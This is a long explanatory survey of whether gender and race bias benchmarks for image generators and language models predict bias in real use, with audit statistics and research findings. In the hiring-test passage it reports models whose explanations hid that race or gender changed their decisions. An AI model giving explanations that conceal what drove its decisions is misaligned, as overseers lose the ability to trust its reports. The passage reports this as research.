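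Reusing the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison much cheaper. A mechanic prompt that leans towards men in the old version will usually do so in the new one, and this shared lean cancels out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. If r is the correlation between the prompts' shares of women in the two versions, the multiplier becomes

1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × ρ × r

which is 10.5 − 10r in this example.

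| Correlation between versions (r) | Pictures per version | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different prompts) | 8,300 | 416 |
| 0.5 | 4,350 | 218 |
| 0.8 | 1,980 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 1,190 | 60 |

The real value of r depends on how the developer changed the product. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that across four versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of men among nurses stayed between 35% and 42%, but the share among social workers fell from 71–80% in the first three versions to 45% in the fourth.

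These numbers are for a claim about prompts in general. An auditor who only wants to know whether the product has changed on a fixed list of prompts needs far fewer pictures, about 400 per version in this example, because differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty. To watch for unannounced changes, an auditor could run the same twenty prompts twenty times each every month and investigate further when the share changes.

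OpenAI already reuses prompts in its safety tests. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it ran the same prompts on the new models and Images 2.0, then applied McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts whose outcome changed. If 60 prompts went from unsafe to safe and 30 went the other way, for example, the test would calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. One of the two new models let through unsafe pictures for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The same method would work for gender, with "shows a woman" as the outcome.

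### What developers publish about new versions

OpenAI promised in March 2025 to measure its progress by the entropy score and the frequency of mixed outputs, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report neither. The closest result in the Images 2.5 card is for hate, which covers pictures that break OpenAI's rules, so a product that drew only male doctors could still get a perfect score.

Google's recent model cards have the same gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives human ratings for text rendering, editing and other skills, but no figures on who appears in the pictures. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also lacks these figures. The Flash model's evaluation did include an automatic diversity rating, but only for the style of "non-natural images". Google also tested both models on regression sets, which are collections of popular requests used to check whether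 a new version is worse than the previous one. Human raters preferred Gemini 3 Pro Image to its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on these sets.

Both companies may still be testing for bias without publishing the figures. Google refers readers to the cards for the underlying Gemini models for more on safety, and says it may update its cards later. OpenAI may still track its 2025 metrics internally. But companies have the prompts, the labelling programs and the old models, so they could repeat a test on each release for much less than an outsider would spend. Without those results, readers can't use the 21% from March 2025 to work out how many women Images 2.5 draws.

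## Do bias scores hold for the prompts people actually write?

In an early trial that OpenAI described in 2023, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. But when OpenAI tested prompts such as "a doctor" in 2025, 86% of the people were men. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Early prototype | Later version, reached through a chat model |
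| Rewriting instructions | Not yet tuned for diversity | Probably the tuned ones |
| Prompts | Whatever trial users asked for | OpenAI's own under-specified prompts |
| Labels | Each picture counted once per attribute, even if it showed several people | Shares of people, possibly from a different classifier |

The prompts are the most likely reason for the reversal. The tuned instructions are a less likely cause because they should have moved a mostly female set of pictures towards an even split, not past it to 86% men. Labelling errors are also less likely, because a classifier would have to label more than 70% of the women as men to reduce even a bare majority of women to 14%.

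But OpenAI may also have changed the model between the prototype and the version it tested in 2025. It doesn't report how the prototype handled the 2025 prompts, or how the finished product handled users' requests. Without either result, the two accounts suggest, but don't prove, that the choice of prompts can reverse a finding.

### From a benchmark to a share in use

A benchmark and a product's users can see different shares of women even if every measurement is correct, because each type of prompt has its own share and people use some types more than others:

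share in use = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + … + fₙ × sₙ

Each f is the fraction of pictured people who come from one type of prompt, and each s is the share of those people who are women. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of prompt | Women within the type | Fraction of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Portraits | 80% | 60% | 48 points |
| Everyday scenes | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
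| All use | | 100% | 65% |

A benchmark that tested only occupations would show 20% women, while users would see nearly two women for every man. If a company built the same model into a tool for business slides, where 60% of prompts were for occupations, 10% for portraits and 30% for everyday scenes, 35% of the people shown would be women.

The mix of prompts can also change how generators rank. A second generator that produced 40% women for occupations, 95% for portraits and 50% for everyday scenes would beat the first on the occupation benchmark. But with the original mix of prompts it would produce 76% women, further from an even split than the first generator's 65%.

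Opposite skews can also cancel out in the total. If 35% of prompts were for occupations, 35% for portraits and 30% for everyday scenes, the first generator would show exactly 50% women overall, although four out of five of the workers it depicted would still be men.

Users' requests also affect who appears in generated images. Suppose 60% of portrait prompts ask for a woman and the rest leave gender open. A generator that follows instructions and draws women half the time when the prompt doesn't specify gender would produce 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% women. Bias benchmarks mostly leave out explicit requests, which is reasonable because developers can change a generator's defaults but not what users want to see. As a result, benchmark scores don't measure who appears in the images people make.

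### What public collections reveal about real prompts

To use the formula, a researcher has to know how often people send each type of prompt. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million pictures and the prompts that Stable Diffusion users wrote for them on Discord, a chat platform. These users wrote about 1.8 million different prompts, or one for every eight pictures.

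Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, searched these prompts for words such as "man", "guy", "woman" and "girl". Of the prompts that mentioned only one gender, 67.8% described women. Studies of occupations had found that Stable Diffusion's pictures showed mostly men, but its users asked for women about twice as often as for men.

The prompts in this analysis produced about 2.4 million pictures, or 17% of the collection. Users probably had a gender in mind for more pictures than that, because the search would miss a prompt for a queen or a named actor. Many of the remaining pictures probably show no people, so the collection doesn't directly show how often users leave a person's gender open.

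Real prompts are also longer, with a median of 23 words in this study, compared with five in a benchmark prompt like "a photo of a doctor". Words like "beautiful" and "sexy" were typical of prompts for women, and "masculine" and "bearded" were typical of prompts for men. A long prompt can therefore contain many clues to gender even if it doesn't state it.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 40 million images from CivitAI, a site where people share images and customized image models, many derived from Stable Diffusion. In a sample of 40,636 images, an attribute classifier detected 6.24 women for every man, or 86% women, the reverse of OpenAI's 86% men. The women looked 24 years old on average, and the men 31.

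CivitAI is an extreme case. In December 2024, the site rated 80% of new images as unsuitable for a general audience, up from 41% in January 2023. Its users also customize models to draw particular subjects and choose which results to post. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users see, but it shows how much a model's output can differ from its results on occupation prompts when people use it for their own purposes.

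Counting men and women would also miss some of the bias on the site. Wagner and Cetinic gave the site's ten most popular models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", using the same seed for every model. The women in the images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes.

Neither collection covers most of today's use. DiffusionDB's users were early adopters, and Asadchy and Schich expect that they were young and comfortable with technology. These users wrote their prompts for a 2022 model, not for a chat assistant that rewrites requests. The two collections contain no requests to ChatGPT or Gemini, and they can't show what people make privately at work or how they edit their own photos.

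OpenAI has better data. It analysed more than 100,000 requests from the DALL·E 3 trial but published the demographic results as a chart without percentages. OpenAI also warns that its published test results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 don't reflect ordinary requests. Outsiders therefore can't fill in the values of f for a current product.

### Everyday prompts

Researchers can still test more than occupations. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts of four types. They worded each prompt five ways, using subjects such as "a person" and "a friend", and made 40 pictures per wording with each of five downloadable models. After they discarded pictures with no recognizable man or woman, pictures with both, and prompts with too few usable pictures, 2.29 million of the 3.2 million pictures remained.

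| Type | Prompts | Where the subjects came from | Share of women across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 1,405 | Americans' descriptions of things they had recently done | Widely spread, with many prompts near 0% |
| Places | 737 | A database of scene types | Mostly low |
| Objects | 500 | Common English nouns | Most often around 40%, with few extremes |
| Occupations | 575 | US labour statistics | Mostly close to 0%, with a few very high |

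Prompts about occupations gave the most one-sided pictures. Girrbach and colleagues point out that earlier research, by concentrating on occupations, had studied an unusually extreme case. The same models would look much less biased if the benchmark used prompts like "a person and a pillow" instead of prompts about carpenters.

The everyday prompts still produced many stereotypes. Women made up 88% of the people caring for babies and 68% of those doing laundry, but 3% of those mowing lawns and 9% of those playing computer games. For general prompts about work, the share of women was 34%. A developer who balanced gender only across occupations might not change any of these figures.

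Occupation prompts don't always favour men. About 90% of the people pictured in veterinary jobs were women. In the United States, about 40% of dentists are women, but three of the five models drew women in at least 70% of their pictures of dentists. OpenAI used the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" to illustrate the early DALL·E 3's tendency to draw young, white women, but a different job might have given the opposite impression.

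Overall, the models drew more men than women, so everyday scenes alone probably don't explain why the people in DALL·E 3's trial pictures were mostly female. Portraits and explicit requests for women are more likely causes, though the study didn't test DALL·E 3. The activities also describe what people do, which may differ from what they ask a generator to draw. The team discarded pictures with both men and women, which excluded many group scenes, and DALL·E 3 was much less skewed on group scenes in OpenAI's tests.

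An older study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, had already found large differences between types of prompts. Naik and Nushi tested DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on occupations, personality traits, everyday situations and the single word "person". For "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. Each figure is based on 50 pictures, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

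The 70% figure for "person" is a poor guide to the results when the prompt described a personality. DALL·E 2 drew only men for 14 traits, including "intelligent", "rational" and "gullible", and at least as many women as men for just five, including "warm" and "sensitive". A user who asked for an intelligent person would have seen a much stronger bias than one who asked for a person.

### Does more detail reduce the bias?

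Small changes in wording can reverse which gender a model mostly draws for a job. Seshadri and colleagues tested four prompt wordings for each of 62 occupations. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Across all the occupations, the apparent amplification of the training data's gender skew ranged from 10.2 points for the wording with "face" to 17.6 for the one with "portrait".

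The same study also used the training captions as prompts. These captions often described clothes, activities or places as well as gender. Amplification fell to 0.7 points, or 2.1 points for captions that didn't state gender. Both are even lower than the 4.4 points the team got by choosing captions that resembled its prompts.

Models may still amplify bias on real prompts, because people rarely write prompts that read like photo captions. The prompts in DiffusionDB may differ from the captions as much as the benchmark's prompts do.

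*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of generated images, includes a small comparison of prompt wordings in Midjourney, a commercial generator. Men made up 82.1% of the people pictured when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% when it described the role instead. The test covered 67 occupations with one picture per wording, so the difference is 11 pictures. This is reasonable evidence that job titles make the skew toward men look larger, but the sample is far too small to support a claim about any one job.

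If the user states a gender, the model usually follows the instruction. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion matched the gender in the caption 98.4% of the time. But when Naik and Nushi asked it for "a male administrative assistant", 60% of the pictures showed women, and when they asked for "a female police officer", 24% showed men. These are some of the worst cases in their study, and both models are now old.

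Naik and Nushi also compared the generated pictures with photos from an image search. The pictures usually resembled the photos more closely when the prompt asked for the gender the model drew by default. A user who asks for the other gender can therefore get it, but in a worse picture.

### A dancer in an unrelated place

Most real prompts describe people in a setting, doing something. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these details change how image generators depict 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the job, as in "a photo of a dancer". Others added a place and activity that fit the job, and the rest added a place and activity unrelated to it. Four recent downloadable models each made ten pictures for each of the 1,656 prompts, for a total of 66,240. A vision-language model then labelled 30 features of each picture, including gender, clothing, objects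 and lighting.

For the jobs the paper highlights, gender hardly changed between the three kinds of prompts. Dancers were women in 98–100% of the pictures, depending on the model, and carpenters were men in 97–100%. Mechanics were men in 94–100%, and no model's share changed by more than eight points. For jobs like these, the results of a short benchmark prompt seem to be a good guide to those of longer ones.

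But the paper lists these jobs as examples of strong, stable associations, so they can't show how often context makes a difference. The attorney example in the study by Seshadri and colleagues may be more typical of other jobs. Attorneys were fairly balanced by gender in Stable Diffusion's training data, and a few words were enough to shift the results toward either gender. Short prompts probably predict the results of real use best for jobs with extreme results and worst for those near an even split.

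Kolli and colleagues also report that unrelated contexts make the pictures more uniform. They measure uniformity as one minus the entropy score, averaged over the features, so a higher number means less variety. It rose from 0.452 to 0.499 when they pooled all the jobs. When they calculated it for each job and then averaged the results, it fell slightly, from 0.724 to 0.694. The unrelated contexts made different jobs look more alike, but on average they didn't make pictures of the same job more uniform. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence that context strengthens stereotypes about particular jobs.

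The paper's rewording test is also less reassuring than it looks. The team found no significant change for 93.3% of job-feature pairs, but the average feature appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures from the shortest prompts, and a feature that rare has little room to change.

### Comics and storyboards

People also ask for images other than photographs. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min et al., 2026) compared photos with storyboards and four-panel comics, using 70 English and 70 Korean prompts about age, disability, gender, religion and three other subjects. Each prompt describes two people and leaves open which has a certain trait or role. In one, a truck driver and an optometrist could both help with an event, but only one does. The researchers judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral.

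Of the photos generated by OpenAI's and Google's commercial models, 25.9% followed the stereotype. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. It was also 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones. A benchmark of English photo prompts would therefore underestimate how often these models follow the stereotype in storyboards and comics.

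It is less clear whether the models are more biased in comics, because a comic has to tell a story and can rarely stay neutral. With English prompts, Google's Nano Banana 2 followed the stereotype in 17% of photos and reversed it in 10%. Both were much more common in comics, at 45% and 36%. Among the pictures that weren't neutral, the stereotyped share fell from 63% in photos to 55% in comics, but only about 19 photos weren't neutral, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

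Park, Min and colleagues found another difference that these rates don't capture. The pictures showed confusion or incompetence when the truck driver failed to help, but a heavy workload when the optometrist did. A picture that reverses a stereotype can therefore still give one character a flattering excuse.

The downloadable models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, gave neutral results in 93.6% of cases, mostly because they couldn't follow the prompts well enough to show who did what. A less capable model can therefore look fairer on this test.

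### The missing comparison

The most direct test would be to score several generators on a bias benchmark, measure their bias on logged user prompts, and check whether the two sets of results correlate. No published study seems to have done this, though a less prominent one may exist. Ten generators would be enough to detect a strong relationship, since a correlation above about 0.63 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could already run DiffusionDB's prompts through downloadable models, but for ChatGPT they would need OpenAI's logs.

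OpenAI did compare artificial and real prompts for a different problem, pictures of public figures. It had GPT-4 write 500 prompts for such pictures, and the finished DALL·E 3 produced none. OpenAI then tried 500 requests from the trial that it already considered likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% did. The real requests were less explicit, and a test with only the artificial ones would have suggested that the problem was gone. The difference is small, since a true rate of up to 0.6% could also give zero in 500 tries. But OpenAI evidently had the requests and tools in 2023 to make the same comparison for gender and race.

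## What do tests on language models show about transfer to real use?

Since 2020, researchers have compared language models' benchmark scores with their results in realistic use, a comparison that image research lacks. They want to measure transfer, the degree to which a benchmark score predicts what happens in real use. They usually calculate the correlation between several models' scores on a benchmark and their scores on a more realistic task. If the correlation is close to 1, a developer can use the benchmark to choose the least biased model for the task, but if it is close to 0, using the benchmark is no better than choosing at random.

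### What a low correlation can mean

The obvious explanation for a low correlation is that the benchmark and the task measure different things. But noise in either measurement also lowers it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark × reliability of task score)

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.8, but each has a reliability of 0.5 (repeated scores on the same test correlate at 0.5), researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.4.

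A study also needs enough models to detect a correlation. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a study of that size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. Researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The models also have to differ enough in their benchmark scores. If their scores vary only a third as much as those of models in general, a correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.4.

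A high correlation can also mislead, because it shows only that two tests put the models in a similar order. The bias could still be twice as large in real use as on the benchmark.

### An early warning from word embeddings

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. A popular bias test called WEAT can check whether words for men are closer to career words and words for women closer to family words. Many researchers assumed that lowering the WEAT score would make software built on the embeddings fairer.

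To test the assumption, the team altered embeddings to make them more or less biased, so that the scores would vary. They then built two applications on each version, one that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech in tweets. They measured how much each application's accuracy differed between groups.

Across hundreds of trained models, the study found no correlation that held reliably. The pronoun task came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for one type of embedding and none for the other. For English hate speech, the result depended on the method used to alter the embeddings. Adjusting finished embeddings gave a positive correlation with one measure of the accuracy gap, while changing the training text gave a negative one.

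Part of the problem was a mismatch between the word lists in the two tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a perfect WEAT score of 0 still led to biased results on pronouns, with an accuracy gap of around 0.1.

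*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation between benchmark scores and application bias depends on the dataset. An earlier study had reported a strong correlation when it used the same dataset to measure both. When the benchmark score came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

### Short tests and bedtime stories

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether short benchmarks predict bias in longer texts, such as the whole documents that today's language models write. They call the benchmarks, which were designed to provoke biased answers, "trick tests", and argue for evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects ("RUTEd").

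One short test has the model identify whom the pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". It compares the model's confidence in the right answer when the pronoun fits the stereotype and when it doesn't. Another test gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities that the next word will be male or female.

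For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and short paragraphs for people learning English. The team used 40 occupations. They counted pronouns to classify each text as being about a man or a woman, and dropped texts with no gendered pronouns.

They calculated three scores, each an average over occupations:

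stereotype = share that fits the stereotype − share that contradicts it

neutrality = size of the gap between the shares of men and women

skew = share of men − share of women

Suppose a model writes about men in 80% of texts about engineers and women in 80% of texts about nurses. Its stereotype and neutrality scores are both 0.6, but its skew is 0 because the two imbalances cancel out.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The middle-sized Llama 2 was the least biased of the three on all the short tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the long tasks. Picking one of the three sizes at random would identify the least biased in three of nine comparisons on average. The published version reports no significant correlation between bias on the short tests and bias in the longer texts.

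This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the short tests to choose a model, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. If the tests picked the best Llama model half the time, two or fewer successes in nine independent comparisons would happen about 9% of the time. The scores were also noisy. With 30 texts per occupation from each Llama model, even a model with no gender preference would get an average neutrality score of about 0.14 instead of 0.

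Results also differed among the long tasks. A model that was relatively fair in bedtime stories was not reliably fair in user profiles, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by replacing the short benchmark with a single realistic one. Lum and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each use. They acknowledge that they didn't base their prompts on a systematic review of what people type.

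### When scores do carry over

Some studies have found strong transfer. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) measured a model's bias both when it only continues a text and when a prompt gives it instructions or examples. The two measurements were strongly correlated, even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found strong transfer, although the bias was larger without the prompts.

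These results are compatible with those of Lum and colleagues, because the experiments mainly changed the question's format and kept the task the same. The results are good evidence that instructions don't remove a model's underlying bias, but they don't show that a pronoun test can predict bias in the bedtime stories a model writes.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a test of anti-Muslim bias, shows that bias scores for individual prompts, as opposed to whole models, agree less as the task changes. Across six models, the average rank correlation between prompts' scores was 0.61 when comparing direct answers with answers given after reasoning. It fell to 0.34 when comparing direct answers with agentic tasks, in which the model acts as an agent instead of just completing a text. About 38% of the prompts with high agentic bias had produced few violent completions in the direct test, so a developer who screened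 prompts with the direct test would have missed them.

### Hiring tests with and without a company

Adding realistic details to a test one at a time can show which of them changes the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this for hiring decisions. Language models decided whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

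These instructions worked in the simple version, where the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four downloadable models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6–9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any of the tests was 12 points.

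The bias consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Diversity language in Meta's description does not seem to explain this, because the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers removed that language.

Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the gap between groups, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet then rejected almost everyone, so an older Claude model replaced it in this test. A model that accepts nobody shows no gap, which a tester could mistake for fairness.

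The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

The experiment leaves out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions in most prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. But it shows that a fix can pass a simple test and fail after a few ordinary details are added.

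### Strong associations, fair decisions

A benchmark can also indicate bias that does not appear in real use. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In the association test, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones.

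The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, in versions that differed only in the applicant's surname. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the study had defined in advance as negligible. The results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite names.

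Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20. This is weak evidence on its own, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. There was also hardly any decision bias to predict, so ranking the models would have been difficult even with a good benchmark. The Gemini result is more convincing because it shows directly that a model can have a strong association and not act on it. It is unclear whether this would hold in a real admissions office, especially since company details easily changed the results in the hiring tests.

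### Real conversations at OpenAI

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) measured bias on real requests rather than on a benchmark. They used 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users wrote between late 2023 and January 2024. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the chatbot is judging.

The team took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They supplied the name through Custom Instructions, a profile that users write, or through Memory, which stores details from earlier chats. At the time, ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats.

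To protect privacy, OpenAI removed personal information and used only conversations for which it had permission. GPT-4o compared the answers, and the researchers worked with the combined results. Human raters saw only examples from two public collections of chats.

GPT-4o judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Answers vary even for the same name, so the team subtracted the cases that went the other way:

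net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs

One prompt was about "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If men and women each got education answers half the time, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype by chance and 25% would reverse it, so the net rate would be 0.

For a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. The rate was much higher for some tasks, especially open-ended ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats would not have shown the higher rate for stories.

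For gender, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with human ratings on 50 pairs of answers. The correlation was lower for race, at 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, so the racial results are much less certain.

An outsider could have replicated only parts of this study. Only OpenAI knew how often its users asked for stories or restaurant tips and could test its models before the final stage of training, a stage that made the measured bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. Outsiders also couldn't fully imitate Memory through the API. For GPT-4o mini, the rates of bias across the 66 tasks under Memory and Custom Instructions had a correlation of 0.94, but the rates under Memory were about twice as high. An outside tester who used Custom Instructions would therefore have found the tasks where bias was most common but underestimated how often it occurred.

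The low rates also don't cover everything a user might call bias. The method compares answers to different users, so a chatbot that made every doctor in its stories a man for all users would score 0. The method also misses any bias related to how people write or what they ask about.

### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a University of Washington study, looked at the characters in stories instead of the users. It had six language models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The study varied the animal and the place, collected 23,800 stories, and used the pronouns to determine each animal's gender. An earlier survey had given about 1,300 people almost the same task. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

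| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

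Only 2.2% of the animals in the models' stories were feminine. The paper reports that people were six times as likely to create a feminine animal, but the survey of people covered only stories set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, so a fairer estimate is about five times. The people surveyed were also mostly readers of a data journalism site, who may not write like parents or children's authors.

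The choice of statistic again changes the ranking. Mistral's model was the second most neutral, but it wrote only nine stories with a feminine animal, all of them cats. Dropping stories without gendered pronouns, as Lum and colleagues did, would have made Mistral's model look the worst of the six. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers tried to reduce bias by training models to avoid gender, which is plausible, but their results can't confirm it.

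*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026), the university's announcement of the study, connects the findings to Google's Gemini Storybook, which produces illustrated stories for children. The study is closer to that use than a list of occupations is, but it tested the language models with a short template and a three-sentence limit. Storybook may give its model different instructions, and parents may specify the character's gender. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, said of such models that "we can only poke at them from the outside".

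### Which lessons apply to image generators?

Researchers could use the correlation design for image generators almost unchanged, but finding enough generators would be hard. Many models can be downloaded, but few companies run widely used image products, and several versions from one company are not independent evidence. Researchers studying commercial systems would therefore have trouble finding 29 systems. They might learn more by changing one detail of the prompt at a time, as Karvonen and Marks did, for example by comparing "a doctor" with "a doctor for our hospital's careers page".

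Bias probably depends on the task in image generators, as it does in language models. Image generators give different results for occupations, everyday activities and comics, so a good score on one is weak evidence about another. OpenAI's method of changing the user's name would work for any image product that uses stored details about its users. A tester could check whether "draw me as a successful professional" produces different jobs for users named Ashley and Anthony.

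The near-zero correlations found for text may not carry over to image models. Lum and colleagues compared single words with whole stories, which are very different outputs, whereas short and long image prompts both produce a picture. Kolli and colleagues found that images of dancers and carpenters kept almost the same gender split when the prompt added a setting. Transfer may therefore be better for images than for text, at least for the most stereotyped jobs.

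The results on neutrality apply least to image generators. A language model can write "the doctor" throughout a story without choosing a gender, but an image generator usually has to choose one to show the doctor's face. The hiring results have no direct equivalent either, because an image generator doesn't decide whom to interview.

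## Does biased output in a test predict effects on people?

Even a test that perfectly predicted which pictures a product makes would not show how those pictures affect people. The user may choose one of several, edit it, ask for more or delete them all. If the user publishes a picture, other people may see it many times or never. Each of these steps can make the skew in the pictures people see differ from the skew a benchmark measured.

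### From generator to viewer

Suppose a product shows women in 30% of its pictures for the prompt "an engineer" and generates four independent pictures at a time. If users pick one at random, 30% of the published pictures will show women. Users who want a woman will find at least one in 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the sets. Users who want a man will have to settle for a woman only when all four pictures show women, which happens in 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the sets. The share of women among published pictures could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 76%, depending on what users want, even if nobody edits a picture or types a second prompt.

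Users' selection matters much less if the four pictures resemble each other. If the product generated four women in 30% of sets and four men in the rest, all three kinds of users would publish pictures of women 30% of the time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o often produced only one gender for a given prompt, so many users could get the other gender only by asking for it.

Some published pictures also get far more views than others. If users publish three pictures of women and seven of men, and each gets 1,000 views, 30% of the views are of women. If one of the pictures of women instead appears on a popular page and gets 100,000 views, 94% are.

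OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its analysis of DALL·E 3 focused on image generation and "does not explore context of use". Its 2025 bias tests also counted the people in generated pictures, regardless of whether anyone would have used the pictures.

Image search offers some evidence on selection, because people there also choose from a set of pictures. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson asked people to pick the best picture for a job from Google's results. Participants preferred pictures that matched the job's gender stereotype, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between the pictures. If people choose generated pictures in the same way, selection will usually enlarge a skew. But someone designing a recruitment poster may deliberately choose against the stereotype, and people using an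 image generator can ask for a new picture, which search users can't do.

### What image searches do to beliefs

Kay and colleagues also changed the share of women in search results and asked people how many women worked in each job. The estimates shifted by about 7% on average. Labroots, a science news site, takes this to mean that search results determine 7% of a person's later opinion. If the 7% is a weight, someone who believed that women held 30% of the jobs and then saw results with 80% women would answer 33.5% (0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 80). This change is small, and Sean Munson, one of the researchers, claimed only a short-term effect.

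Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran a larger experiment with 423 Americans who completed it. Participants looked up 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture from Google Images or a description from Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

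The team compared how far the ratings were from 0 in either direction. The picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from 0 than those of the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. If a rating is read as a gender split, a difference of this size would move a job from 65% men to 68%. The difference was much larger for some jobs. People who searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, and those who searched for pictures rated it at −0.62.

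Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who links men with science will sort faster when words for men and words for science share a key. The picture group showed more of this bias than the control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale, but did not differ reliably from the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group. Guilbeault told Stanford (2024) that the effect is "not a flash in the pan", but the paper calls the implicit results suggestive, partly because these scores were less stable across the team's studies.

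The main ratings came right after each upload, so they may partly reflect the picture a participant had just chosen rather than a lasting belief. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used a similar design to study age, and 459 people completed the task. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average worker in that job to be 5.5 years younger than participants who uploaded a picture of a man did.

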